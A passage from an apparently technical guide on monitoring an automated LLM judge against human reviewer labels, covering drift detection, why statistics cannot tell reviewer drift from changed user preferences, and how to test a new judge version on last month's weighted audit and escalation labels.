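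| Alarms on audits | Covered if the delay is unrelated to the label | Covered | Detected if they raise the risk above the limit |
| Frozen anchors | No new labels needed | Part of the baseline | Not detected |

No statistical method can determine whether a shift in human standards is a mistake, because the labels look the same either way. If the reviewers have drifted from the written guidelines, the operator should retrain them and keep the judge, but if users now want shorter answers, for example, the judge is out of date.

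When the operator knows about a change in advance, they can often avoid the delay. Before switching to a new version of the judge, they can run it on last month's labelled items, since the human answers don't depend on which judge is used. In the running example, these items are about 1,200 audits, each with weight 20, and 6,000 escalated items with weight 1. The test is fair if the reviewers didn't see the old judge's verdicts and nobody used these labels to develop the new version. After a change in the reviewers' guidelines, the old labels no longer apply, and the operator has to return to full escalation and collect new ones.
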